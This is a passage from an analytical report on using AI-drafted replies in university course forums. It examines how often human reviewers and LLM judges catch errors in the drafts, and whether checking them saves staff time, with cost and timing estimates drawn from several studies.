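Other professionals also edit AI drafts heavily. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports that schoolteachers reworded the AI's feedback and clarified its grades instead of treating them as final. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. This is evidence that reviewers don't accept drafts blindly, but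 people who edit for tone can still miss factual errors, such as a wrong dose.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure a catch rate directly by planting the errors themselves, since they then know where every one is. The clearest example is a radiology study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes in detail. The researchers had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

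| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion had caught the error, so the last column in effect shows how often each group caught errors. All three groups were right about four times out of five when the suggestion was right. Following the suggestion must have helped, but it is hard to believe that practising radiologists would have rated only a fifth of the images correctly on their own. They could probably have recognised most of the errors they missed. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, either by following it or by making some other mistake.

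A second study supports the same conclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, but wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with no advice.

However, clinicians don't always defer to automated diagnoses. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, so they must have rejected it in most of the others.

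In the medical studies, reviewers caught from about 20% to about 75% of errors, depending on the task and the people. None of these studies involved forum answers. A mammogram rating is a single category that the reader accepts or rejects, while a forum draft includes reasoning, which a TA can often show to be wrong by working through it. Errors in forum drafts should therefore be easier to catch, if the TA checks the reasoning.

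### Why reviewers miss errors they could find

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where pilots followed automated cues that other instruments contradicted. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. The Kanpur TAs seem to have avoided errors of omission, since they often added things the AI had left out, but they had trouble with errors of commission. A TA can notice a gap in a draft just by knowing what the student needs to hear, but has to doubt a finished sentence before checking it.

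*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists four conditions that make automation bias more likely: a high workload, a complex task, little time, and trust in the system. A course forum before a deadline can meet all four. Trust also tends to grow with use. In the LearnLM trial, tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 in seven weeks, and one tutor said they had come to feel disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. Such trust is reasonable when most drafts are good, but it makes the occasional bad one easier to miss.

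People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. On a course forum, a TA can check a deadline in seconds but may have to reconstruct a proof to check it. A tired TA therefore has the most reason to accept a draft without checking it when the question is hard and conceptual, which is also where the EPFL model's answers had the least depth and the expert raters disagreed most. Asking the AI to explain its answer won't reliably help, because explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

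Fluent writing may add to the problem, since a model's wrong answers lack the confusion that warns a teacher to read a student's work more closely. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language worsens automation bias, but the review found no study that tested this directly. Radiologists deferred to the mammogram suggestions even though these were bare categories with no prose, so fluency isn't necessary for automation bias.

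Length probably matters at least as much. In the Kanpur trial, the AI's feedback averaged 129 words per program, while feedback from TAs working alone averaged 13. One TA's entire comment was "For 'e' you have given two cases, so its calling two functions", which a colleague could verify by looking at one line of code. A draft ten times as long contains many more claims, and a TA who finds the first three correct will be tempted to assume the rest are too.

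### Rare errors

Radiologists and airport baggage screeners miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which university students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type called a blast cell. When 10% of the pictures showed blast cells, students missed 51.1% of the blast cells on average. They missed a smaller share when blast cells were more common, but raised more false alarms. The students had practised with feedback and knew the proportion of blast cells before each round.

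Fatigue can't easily explain this pattern, because a tired person would make more mistakes of both kinds. The students seem to have changed how much evidence they needed before saying "blast cell".

The same shift would make sense for someone reviewing drafts. Suppose a TA feels a vague doubt about 60% of wrong drafts and 20% of sound ones. If half of all drafts are wrong, a doubt is justified 75% of the time and is worth following up. If 9% are wrong, it is justified only 23% of the time, and if 2% are wrong, only 6%. The TA would then repeatedly spend ten minutes on a suspicious derivation only to find that it was fine. After a few weeks, most people would stop looking into mild doubts and would miss many of the real errors.

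Having several people look at each item and going with the majority can increase the number of misses. Epping and colleagues found that when 10% of the pictures showed blast cells, the majority verdict of seven people missed more of them than a single person did. If each person is right less than half the time, a majority is more likely to be wrong than any one of them. A forum could avoid this by letting a single objection hold up a draft, but that would cause more false alarms.

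These results come from students classifying pictures of cells, so applying the 51% figure to forum drafts would be a mistake. A TA reads a draft for minutes and can settle a doubt by calculation, whereas someone unsure about a cell image can only look again. TAs, like the students, are probably reluctant to act on a doubt when most of their past doubts were unfounded.

### Whether better models weaken review

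If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a more accurate model should lower the catch rate. Lijo has worked out how this would happen even with a perfectly sensible reviewer.

In the model, a draft is wrong with probability *q*. If there is an error, the reviewer needs *k* minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error which the reviewer has not found is *q* × e^(−*V*/*k*). An error that gets through costs *L* minutes of somebody's time, and one that the reviewer finds costs *R* minutes to repair. Another minute of checking has about a 1-in-*k* chance of finding an error that is there, and finding it saves *L* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile until the chance of an unfound error has fallen to

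*k* / (*L* − *R*)

The error rate *q* does not appear in this expression, so a reviewer who starts with worse drafts checks for longer but stops at the same remaining risk. Lijo's example uses *k* = 5, *L* = 600 and *R* = 10, which gives a stopping point of 0.85%. The catch rates in the table follow from these numbers.

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Best checking time | Catch rate | Wrong answers that get through |
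|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11.8 minutes | 91% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, the catch rate falls sharply as the AI improves, but students receive no more wrong answers than before. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself indicate bad reviewing. Better drafts save the reviewer time in the model, and students see fewer errors only once the drafts are so good that checking them is no longer worthwhile.

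Students bear most of the harm from a wrong answer, *L*, and a TA who never hears about that harm may act as if it were small. With *L* = 60 and *R* = 2, the stopping point rises to 8.6%, and a TA who receives drafts with a 9% error rate has almost no reason to check them. What looked like complacency at Kanpur could partly be a response to this weak incentive, which better training in spotting errors would not change.

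Reviewers do serious harm when they overestimate the model's accuracy. If the reviewer in the first row of the table believed that only 0.9% of drafts were wrong, they would check for about 20 seconds instead of 12 minutes, catch 6% of the errors and let through wrong answers at a rate of 8.5%. This would look like a large saving if only review time were measured.

Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking business briefs against company filings. When the reviewer's estimate of the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the estimate was correct. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the estimate was correct. The experiment supports the model's logic but is not evidence about how people behave. Even the AI reviewer did not follow the model closely, since it tended to check everything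 or nothing.

Nobody has yet measured how the share of errors reviewers catch changes when a course moves to a stronger model, but students will usually benefit either way. If a model is wrong 9% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, 4.5% of answers reach students with a mistake. A model that is wrong less than 4.5% of the time would send students fewer mistakes even if reviewers caught none. The remaining errors may be subtler and each do more harm, but they would have to be much more harmful to outweigh a large drop in their number.

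The risk of missing a wrong answer is greatest when a model's reliability varies but the reviewer's trust in it stays the same. For example, a TA might approve fifty good answers to typed questions and then review a draft based on a photograph of handwritten notes. Models still misread such photographs much more often than they make mistakes in typed mathematics. The TA will probably read this draft less carefully because of the earlier answers, even though they are weak evidence that it is correct.

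## What checking costs in staff time

Checking every AI draft carefully could take a reviewer longer than answering the questions without AI. The case for review, however, depends on the assumption that drafting and checking together take less staff time than answering unaided.

### The break-even condition

Staff have to read the student's question either way, so the comparison starts after that. Without AI, an answer takes *w* minutes to write. With AI, the reviewer first spends *r* minutes checking the draft. A share *a* of drafts are usable as they are, and a share *b* need a repair that takes *e* minutes. The rest are no use, so the reviewer writes an answer from scratch, which again takes *w* minutes. The average time per question with AI is therefore

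*r* + *be* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*w*

This is less than *w* when

*r* + *be* < (*a* + *b*)*w*

The right-hand side is the writing that the drafts replace. The left-hand side is the checking and repair that staff do instead.

On EPFL's calculus forum, the instructor endorsed 26.3% of answers unchanged (*a* = 0.263) and edited or commented on another 29% (*b* = 0.29). Barghorn and colleagues don't report how long any of this took, so the times here are assumptions. If an answer takes 5 minutes to write and a repair takes half as long, the condition is

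*r* + 0.29 × 2.5 < 0.553 × 5

which gives *r* < 2.04. The instructor would have to check each draft in about two minutes to save any time at all. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

| Time to write an answer | Limit on checking if repairs take no time | If repairs take half as long as a new answer | If repairs take as long as a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
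| 5 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

Better drafts raise the limit on checking time a lot. The tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* approved 74.4% of drafts unchanged, so checking could take up to 74% of the time needed to write a message before it outweighs the time saved, even if the rest of the drafts were useless. For EPFL, the middle column gives a limit of 41%. But the tutors' messages were only about a line long. If a message takes 30 seconds to write, the tutor has to check the draft within about 22 seconds, and a draft can save at most half a minute.

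The formula's first weakness is that *a* depends partly on the reviewer. Someone who approves every answer unread has *a* = 1 and *r* close to zero, so the saving appears perfect. But staff later spend some of that time on follow-up questions and complaints about marks. If 4% of answers went out wrong and each took staff 20 minutes to deal with, that would add 0.8 minutes per question, or about 40% of the two minutes available at EPFL.

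It also treats checking and writing as separate jobs, when both can involve working out the answer. Suppose the 5 minutes include 3 of thinking and 2 of typing. A reviewer who solves the problem before judging the draft still spends the 3 minutes, so the draft can save only typing. With EPFL's shares and one-minute repairs, the reviewer then has 0.553 × 2 − 0.29 × 1 = 0.82 minutes, or 49 seconds, to read the draft and compare it with their own answer. Solving the problem first is probably the most reliable way to check a draft, but it can save little time.

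### Long drafts and short replies

AI drafts are often much longer than the replies they replace. In the Kanpur trial by Ahmed and colleagues, the AI's drafts averaged 129 words, compared with 13 for an unaided TA's replies. Reading the draft would take 32 seconds at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, while typing the shorter reply would take 20 seconds at 40 words a minute. A TA who saw the bug straight away could type a reply in less time than it would take to read the draft.

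The Kanpur TAs also added their own comments to about 83% of the replies that started from a draft. If adding a comment took as long as replying unaided, then *a* = 0.17, *b* = 0.83 and *e* = *w*, and the drafts would save time only if checking took less than 17% of the time needed for an unaided reply. Adding a comment may have been quicker, since the draft already contained some of what the TA needed to say. But a TA who keeps the AI's text and still writes a full reply does more work than they would without a draft.

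Extra text can also raise questions that take time to settle. The EPFL model's reply about the limit comparison test warns that the test "may be inconclusive" if the ratio tends to zero or infinity. This is true in some cases, but if *aₙ*/*bₙ* tends to zero, both series have positive terms and the series of *bₙ* converges, then the series of *aₙ* also converges. The reviewer has to decide whether "may be" is good enough or the student needs the full rule, even though the student asked only a yes-or-no question.

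Asking the model for shorter drafts is probably the easiest way to reduce *r*, but it won't always work, because a short draft can be hard to check if it leaves out the reasoning. At Kanpur, the AI wrote one hint as a question about what the student should check before removing an item from a stack. To judge this hint, the TA had to find where the student's program removed an item and see whether a check was missing. When a hint states the mistake directly, the TA knows what to look for.

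### Why the EPFL instructor rarely edited

The instructor often found editing harder than commenting or writing a new reply, because the sentences in a mathematical explanation depend on one another. In the AI-written answer to the Bolzano–Weierstrass question, for example, an editor who corrects the value of *a₁* to 0 must also remove the claim that the sequence has a minimum, explain that the terms approach −1 without reaching it, and fix an earlier line about the odd-numbered terms. The editor would then still need to answer the student's question about the theorem.

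The instructor could write a separate comment saying that the theorem only guarantees that a convergent subsequence exists, and that the infimum here is a limit the sequence never reaches. That takes two sentences and no reading back and forth. But the faulty text stays on the page, so a comment works well for an incomplete answer and poorly for a false one. The instructor said that commenting on the model's answer instead of drafting a full reply left them free to concentrate on the deeper ideas.

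Essay markers seem to find editing easier. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports that the Michigan TAs modified 806 comments after inserting a suggestion, but asked the AI for a new suggestion only 230 times. Each suggestion covered a single item on the marking scheme, so a TA could add a hint or cut a clause without affecting anything else. Answers from a forum tool might also be easier to correct if the tool wrote them in short, independent parts.

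### Measured times

The only timing of a forum instructor reading AI answers comes from EPFL's preparations. The course instructor rated 40 answers from each candidate model for correctness, relevance and completeness, which took about 3.5 hours per model, or just over 5 minutes per answer. This is a high estimate of *r*, because filling in three ratings takes longer than deciding whether to approve. But if live checking took that long, the EPFL drafts would save time only on questions that need at least 13 minutes or so to answer. Staff replies on that forum were short, so few can have taken that long.

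Careful marking at Michigan took a similar amount of time. An expert spent over 13 hours judging 60 essays against 35 criteria each, which is about 13 minutes per essay and 22 seconds per judgement.

Three trials timed staff with and without AI drafts, though none involved a course forum. Ahmed and colleagues measured how long each Kanpur TA took from opening a request to sending feedback. TAs who received question-style drafts were significantly slower than unaided TAs (*p* = 0.03), while those who received direct hints showed no significant difference. The comparison covered only 15 requests with question-style drafts, 7 with direct hints and 17 without AI. A few TAs handled several requests each, so one slow TA could account for much of the gap. The unaided group is also a poor baseline if two of its TAs did use ChatGPT.

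The Princeton trial is much larger. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how long TAs took to deal with feedback after grading each answer, for 2,461 submissions in autumn 2025. An AI feedback draft from OpenAI's o4-mini added 10.55 seconds on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 19 seconds. Over the 1,410 submissions with drafts, that is roughly four hours in total, or 22 minutes for each of the 11 TAs.

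Most of those seconds may have gone into giving more feedback rather than checking drafts. Feedback was optional, and drafts raised the share of submissions that received it by 10.8 percentage points. If all the added time went into this extra feedback, each piece took about 98 seconds, which is plausible.

On a forum every question needs a reply, so the more relevant comparison is among the 664 timed submissions where TAs did give feedback. Those with drafts took 25 seconds longer than those without. The interval runs from 6 seconds faster to 56 seconds slower, so the difference could easily be chance, but a large saving is unlikely. The drafts also affected which submissions got feedback, so this isn't a clean experiment. The TAs don't seem to have found that the drafts saved much work either, since they used one in 60% of the feedback they gave on the first homework and in 34% on the last.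 One explained that "it takes me longer to also proof-read the template".

At Michigan, the software logged the time between a TA's first and last action on each essay. TAs took about as long with GPT-4o's suggestions as without them, but they wrote an average of 286 words of feedback per essay with the suggestions and 157 without them.

### Reported savings

The Michigan TAs nevertheless described the AI as time-saving, and one said that giving feedback was "much quicker with the AI". This doesn't necessarily contradict the log. They produced 82% more words in the same time, so each comment probably was quicker. In interviews before the trial, TAs had said that wording comments individually took most of their time. The suggestions removed much of that work, and the TAs used the time to write more comments. This is a real improvement for an essay that the student will revise, but longer feedback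 doesn't help a forum student who needs only one sentence.

Reports of lower workload from forum studies need the same caution. Miroyan and colleagues report that EdBot reduced TAs' effort, but they don't say by how much in their abstract. The TAs mostly deleted text, which probably took seconds, but that doesn't show how long they spent reading. Van Mullem and colleagues also conclude that the Ghent tool reduces educators' workload, but they didn't time the educators.

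| Study | Measured staff time | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Longer with question-style drafts, no clear difference with direct hints | The researchers had expected drafts to make TAs faster |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | 10.55 seconds longer per submission | TAs found it easier to start writing but had to proofread |
| *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* | About the same | TAs called the suggestions time-saving |
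| Barghorn and colleagues | No timing of live review | The instructor found many answers a useful starting point |
| Van Mullem and colleagues | None | The researchers conclude that workload falls |

None of the three timed trials found a time saving. All three used models that newer ones now outperform, and better drafts should raise *a* and reduce repairs. They may change *r* less, since a correct derivation takes as long to verify as a subtly wrong one. A course using a late-2026 model may well save time, particularly on questions that need long explanations, but this would need to be measured.

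Edit counts like those of Qiao and colleagues can't replace timing, because an instructor may think for ten minutes before correcting one symbol. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) describes a better method. Four people with accounting experience each edited 200 AI answers, and the researchers timed every edit from when the person received the answer to when they submitted the new version. These times include both reading and repair, or *r* + *e*.

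A forum could collect the same data by logging when a TA opens a draft and when they publish the reply. To measure how long unaided answers take, it could withhold the draft on a random half of questions. If reply times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, about 400 questions in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute difference. The Ghent course, with 1,140 questions, could run this test in one semester.

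### Computing costs

Van Mullem and colleagues calculated a cost of $5.67 for a semester of drafts from Gemini 3 Flash, or about half a US cent per question. Checking the drafts costs far more. If a TA earns $20 an hour and spends two minutes on each draft, checking all 1,140 costs $760.

Price is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model. The cheapest model in the Ghent comparison cost 0.306 cents per question and the most expensive 4.189 cents, a difference of about $44 over the whole semester. If the reviewer is paid $20 an hour, the most expensive model would make up that difference by saving 7 seconds of checking per draft. The saving might be smaller than that, since the Ghent scores improved only slightly among the best models. Instructors should still compare models mainly by how long their drafts take to check.

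Barghorn and colleagues estimate that EPFL's small model was about 56 times cheaper to run than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cost $0.05 per million tokens of input and $0.15 per million of output, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. If the model's answers were as long as its training examples, the term's 569 questions would have cost about $0.14 on EPFL's system and $8.26 on GPT-5, a saving of only about $8. The university also had other reasons to use its own machines, including privacy.

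### Set-up costs

Preparing a custom system takes far more staff time. At EPFL, besides the team's work on the training data, the instructor rated answers from five base models and four fine-tuned ones. At 3.5 hours per model, this would have taken about 31 hours. Five instructors then made about 375 ratings of the final model's answers, which would have taken another 33 hours at the same pace. Weekly meetings during the term would add 14 hours if each lasted an hour and the term had 14 weeks. The total is about 78 hours of teaching staff time, not counting the developers' time.

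Fine-tuning the model took 3 hours on 16 H100 processors. The experiments as a whole used about 1,900 processor-hours, which would cost about $5,700 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour.

If checking an EPFL draft took one minute and the other times stayed the same, each question would take 3.96 minutes instead of 5, and staff would save about 10 hours over a term's 569 questions. Recovering the 78 hours would take eight terms, and the model would be obsolete well before then. But much of that time went into research that another course wouldn't need to repeat. A course that imports last year's forum into a commercial tool can finish setup in an hour or two and recover that time within a few weeks.

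Some preparation has a second use. The Michigan researchers met the economics instructor every week for four months while they developed their tool, and part of the work was rewriting vague marking criteria. One had asked students to "perform a thorough welfare analysis". The new version told them to explain why the market loses value under the policy and to mention that the loss is large. The AI needed this detail, but it also helps TAs who mark by hand. The Ghent team can reuse its 170 reference answers to test every new model.

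Staff will also have more drafts to check if quick answers encourage students to ask more questions. In the EPFL example, with a saving of about a minute per question, staff would work as many hours as before if students asked 26% more questions, though they would be helping with more of them.

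## Directing the reviewer's attention

If checking every draft carefully takes more time than the drafts save, staff can check some closely and skim the rest. They then need a way to tell which drafts are likely to be wrong.

In the hypothetical course, 103 of the 1,140 drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch half the errors and miss about 51. If software flags a fifth of the drafts, and these include 60% of the wrong ones, about 27% of flagged drafts are wrong, compared with 4.5% of the others. If reviewers then catch 75% of the errors in flagged drafts and still catch half of the rest, they miss 36 instead of 51. But they will probably read unflagged drafts less carefully. If they catch fewer than about 12% of the errors in those, students receive more wrong answers than without the flags.

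### Sorting questions by type

In autumn 2025, Barghorn and colleagues added a step to the EPFL system that sorts student questions into eight categories: lecture content, misunderstandings of an exercise, requests for a hint, requests to check an answer, requests for a full solution, unrelated questions, questions posted in the wrong place, and others. The instructor devised the categories and can change the prompt for each.

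A general-purpose model, GPT-OSS-120b, sorts the questions, and the software limits it to exactly one category for each. Some questions fit more than one. The EPFL student who asked whether an argument was sufficient, and then what it means to "calculate", wanted both a check and an explanation. This measure has been used in a course, but Barghorn and colleagues don't report how often the sorting was right or whether the separate prompts led to fewer deletions.

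Sorting student questions into broad groups may be fairly easy. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a system for programming classes that sorted 274 student questions into 175 that called for critical thinking and 99 that asked for a direct answer. Two instructors checked the labels, and the paper reports 95.99% agreement. But sorting into two groups is easier than sorting into eight, and the instructors judged labels the system had already chosen, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

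A course can also send some questions straight to staff, without an AI draft. Barghorn and colleagues suggest this for difficult questions but did not try it. In their evaluation, the instructor manually sorted questions by difficulty. Software might do this badly, because a hard question can look routine. The question about the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, for example, was one sentence long and concerned a standard exercise.

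Sending questions straight to staff based on the kind of help the student wants looks more practical. The EPFL model handled requests for checks and hints badly, and these requests made up a third of the test questions. If the live forum had the same mix, staff would have answered about 188 of its 569 questions without a draft. This would have taken them little extra time, since these replies are often short. But a course would have to repeat the evaluation with each new model, because a stronger one might handle hints well.

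Another option is to let the model decline to answer. If the course material makes a question difficult to answer, the Berkeley prompt that Mittal and colleagues print tells the model to say that it doesn't know and that the student should wait for staff. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a campus tutor that asks a short clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and tells the student when it can't find evidence in the course material. These rules can catch a missing document or an unclear question, but they wouldn't catch a wrong derivation that the model presents with confidence.

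*CHiLLER* (2026) addresses a related task, grading short answers. It predicts a grade and a confidence score for each answer, and sends any answer with confidence below a threshold to the teacher. The researchers fine-tuned it on 657 answers from one course and replayed the process on 180 others, 12 of which received grades at least two marks away from the teacher's. How well confidence matched accuracy depended strongly on the course. In one test, a grader with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that only asked for full marks. Forum questions would probably be harder, because students' answers to the same 45 questions resemble one another, while a forum question may be new.

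### Language models as judges

Staff can have a second language model grade each draft before they see it, then read the drafts with low grades more closely. Whether this is safe depends mainly on how many wrong drafts the second model gives high grades.

At EPFL, the judge was OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored the correctness of the model's answer as 0, 1 or 2, given the student's question, the course passage and the instructor's answer. Barghorn and colleagues compared its scores for the 150 test answers with the instructors' majority verdicts. In 4% of cases, the judge rated an answer fully correct and the instructors rated it incorrect. In 6.7%, the instructors rated an answer fully correct and the judge rated it incorrect. Barghorn and colleagues conclude that automated ratings are reasonably dependable for correctness.

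That conclusion is too generous if the judge's job is to find errors. The 4% is six of all 150 answers, but the instructors rated only 19 answers incorrect. The judge therefore passed nearly a third of the incorrect answers as fully correct. With so few incorrect answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 55%. The judge also failed about 10 of the 113 fully correct answers, or 9%.

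If the judge passed every "mostly correct" answer and all the fully correct ones it didn't fail, 6 of the 127 answers it passed would be incorrect. That rate of about 5% is the lowest possible, compared with 12.7% for all the answers. A course could still reasonably read the failed drafts first, but it couldn't treat the others as checked and release them unread.

The judge was much less useful for other faults. Across correctness, relevance and completeness, it gave the same rating as the instructors 55.3% of the time, while the human raters agreed with one another about 80% of the time on these measures. It was also stricter than most instructors on medium-difficulty questions. Where people disagree, as they did about relevance, it isn't clear what a judge should match. The usual method of choosing a judge reduces several human ratings to one "correct" label and counts how often the judge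 agrees with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that this method can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the one a better method selects.

A judge can miss far fewer errors when it has an authoritative answer to compare with. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested this on legal questions that officials had already answered. Human raters called 28% of the AI's answers incorrect, and the judge wrongly passed only about 3% of those, or 0.9% of all answers. But it also failed 15% of the correct answers, sometimes for lacking detail even though they were consistent with the official answer. For a forum, these false alarms are better than missed errors, since a reviewer can check a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed error reaches a student.

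### The missing reference answer

The EPFL judge also had a reference answer written by the instructor, and it still missed nearly a third of the errors. A new question on a live forum has no reference answer, so a judge there would probably miss more.

The Ghent judge can't work at all without one, since all it does is compare a draft with an expert's answer. Van Mullem and colleagues measured its agreement with an expert by weighted kappa. In the version they used, this is

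κ = 1 − (average gap between the two scores) / (average gap expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge reached 0.655, so its average gap from the expert was about a third of what chance would produce. It gave exactly the expert's score 55% of the time. These figures are probably a little high, because the team used the same 100 answers to refine the judge's instructions. A one-point gap can also matter a lot. If the expert gives a 2 and the judge gives a 3, the judge has passed an answer that the expert considers unfit to show a student.

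This is a good tool for choosing a model or a prompt before term, when an expert has time to write reference answers. It is of little use for new questions during term, because an expert who had written a reference answer could post it to the student.

A system could use a retrieved answer from an earlier term as the reference, but judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and found that even strong judges often relied on their training instead. The replacement answers were artificial, but courses do have conventions that differ from common usage. If a course includes the extra cache lookup in effective access time, a judge might pass a draft that uses the simpler formula, even though the reference shows the course's version.

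### Berkeley's judge and component tests

In a November 2025 study, Mittal and colleagues built a judge for Berkeley's data science forum and used it to test each part of their drafting system. After practising on 20 questions, two experienced TAs rated 180 answers for factual accuracy, relevance and style without knowing which model had written each one. After one discussion, they gave the same score 85% of the time for accuracy, 80% for relevance and 75% for style.

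The best judge, DeepSeek-V3, matched the TAs' scores exactly more than 70% of the time on all three measures, and close to 90% of the time on factual accuracy. GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's reasoning models were less consistent. But high agreement is easy to reach when most answers are good. The judge later gave Edison's answers an average of 4.55 out of 5 for accuracy, so between 55% and 89% of them must have received a 5. If the TAs' scores had a similar average, a judge that gave every answer a 5 would have matched 55% to 89% of them without finding any errors.

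Two features of its design make this judge bad at detecting errors. Its instructions describe it as a kind grader and tell it to choose the higher score when in doubt. It also treats staff replies as the gold standard, but TAs produced those replies with an earlier AI assistant. If a TA missed an error in one of that assistant's drafts, the judge would reward a new draft for repeating it.

The component tests are more useful for deciding where to spend effort. Mittal and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing which of the four collections of course material to search, all using GPT-4o. The F1 score in the table is 1 if the system searches exactly the collections that TAs thought relevant, and is lower if it omits a relevant collection or adds an unnecessary one.

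| How the system chooses what to search | F1 score | Factual accuracy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses freely | 0.806 | 4.51 |
| The model also sees a category the student selected | 0.807 | 4.54 |
| The model must search at least one collection | 0.841 | 4.57 |
| It must search, and may search again after reading the results | 0.845 | 4.62 |
| It must search, then tries again after feedback from a judge | 0.848 | 4.51 |
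| It chooses the collection and the search terms in two separate steps | 0.891 | 4.69 |
| The system follows rules written by TAs (Edison) | 0.905 | 4.54 |

The accuracy scores have margins of error between 0.12 and 0.16, so most of the differences could be chance. Still, there is no sign that the judge's feedback made answers more accurate. The F1 score was higher with the feedback, but it was nearly as high when the model was simply required to search something. The student's choice of category made almost no difference either.

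By these ratings, changing the model made little difference. On 1,000 questions, average accuracy ranged from 4.50 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 4.65 for GPT-4.1, and all the models scored at least 2.98 out of 3 for style. Changing the retrieval method helped more. On 111 questions about assignments, the method that followed the structure of the documents found 95% of the relevant material in its top five results, compared with 72% for a standard embedding method. A reviewer who can see those five results has a good chance of finding the right material even when the model used the wrong result.

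### AI checkers without a reference

Newer models can find many errors with nothing to compare against. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different ones.

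A course could likewise show each draft to several judges and flag it if any of them objects. But their false alarms would also add up, and Litvak did not measure those. If three judges each independently failed 9% of sound drafts, as the EPFL judge did, together they would flag about 25% of them.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The TAs at IIT Kanpur often added what the AI had left out but never deleted its false statements, so it might work well to have an AI checker look for false statements and human reviewers look for omissions. Nobody seems to have tried this on a course forum, and errors that someone deliberately introduced into a paper may be easier for an AI checker to find than errors made by a similar model.

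### Changing what the reviewer sees

Bots++ lets staff open the course material a draft is based on. A review screen could also show the relevant passage beside each claim, so the TA doesn't have to look for it.

The best experiment on showing sources used members of the public. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 US adults answer difficult factual questions with help from an AI whose answers were sometimes wrong. The researchers varied whether the AI's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

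| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when the answers came without explanations. A forum draft nearly always includes an explanation, so the closer match is the last row, where the reduction was about 6 points. Most people (189 of 308) never clicked a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

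TAs know the subject, and the experiment used questions that most people get wrong, so the percentages won't carry over to a course. But TAs may well click on sources as rarely as the participants did, which is a reason to print the passage next to the claim instead of linking to it. Reading the passage takes time, though. For wrong answers with explanations, participants took about 23 seconds longer when sources were present, a noticeable part of the two minutes or so a reviewer has before a draft stops saving time. Sources also help little with a derivation written for a new question, because no course document contains it.

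The table also shows that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, so cutting surplus paragraphs from drafts might help reviewers catch errors as well as save them reading time. But reviewers need enough reasoning to check. In the same experiment, three of the wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves, and people agreed with those 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Without the figures, nobody could have noticed the contradiction. A sensible draft would probably keep each step of the argument and drop the background, but no course has tested whether that helps reviewers catch more errors.

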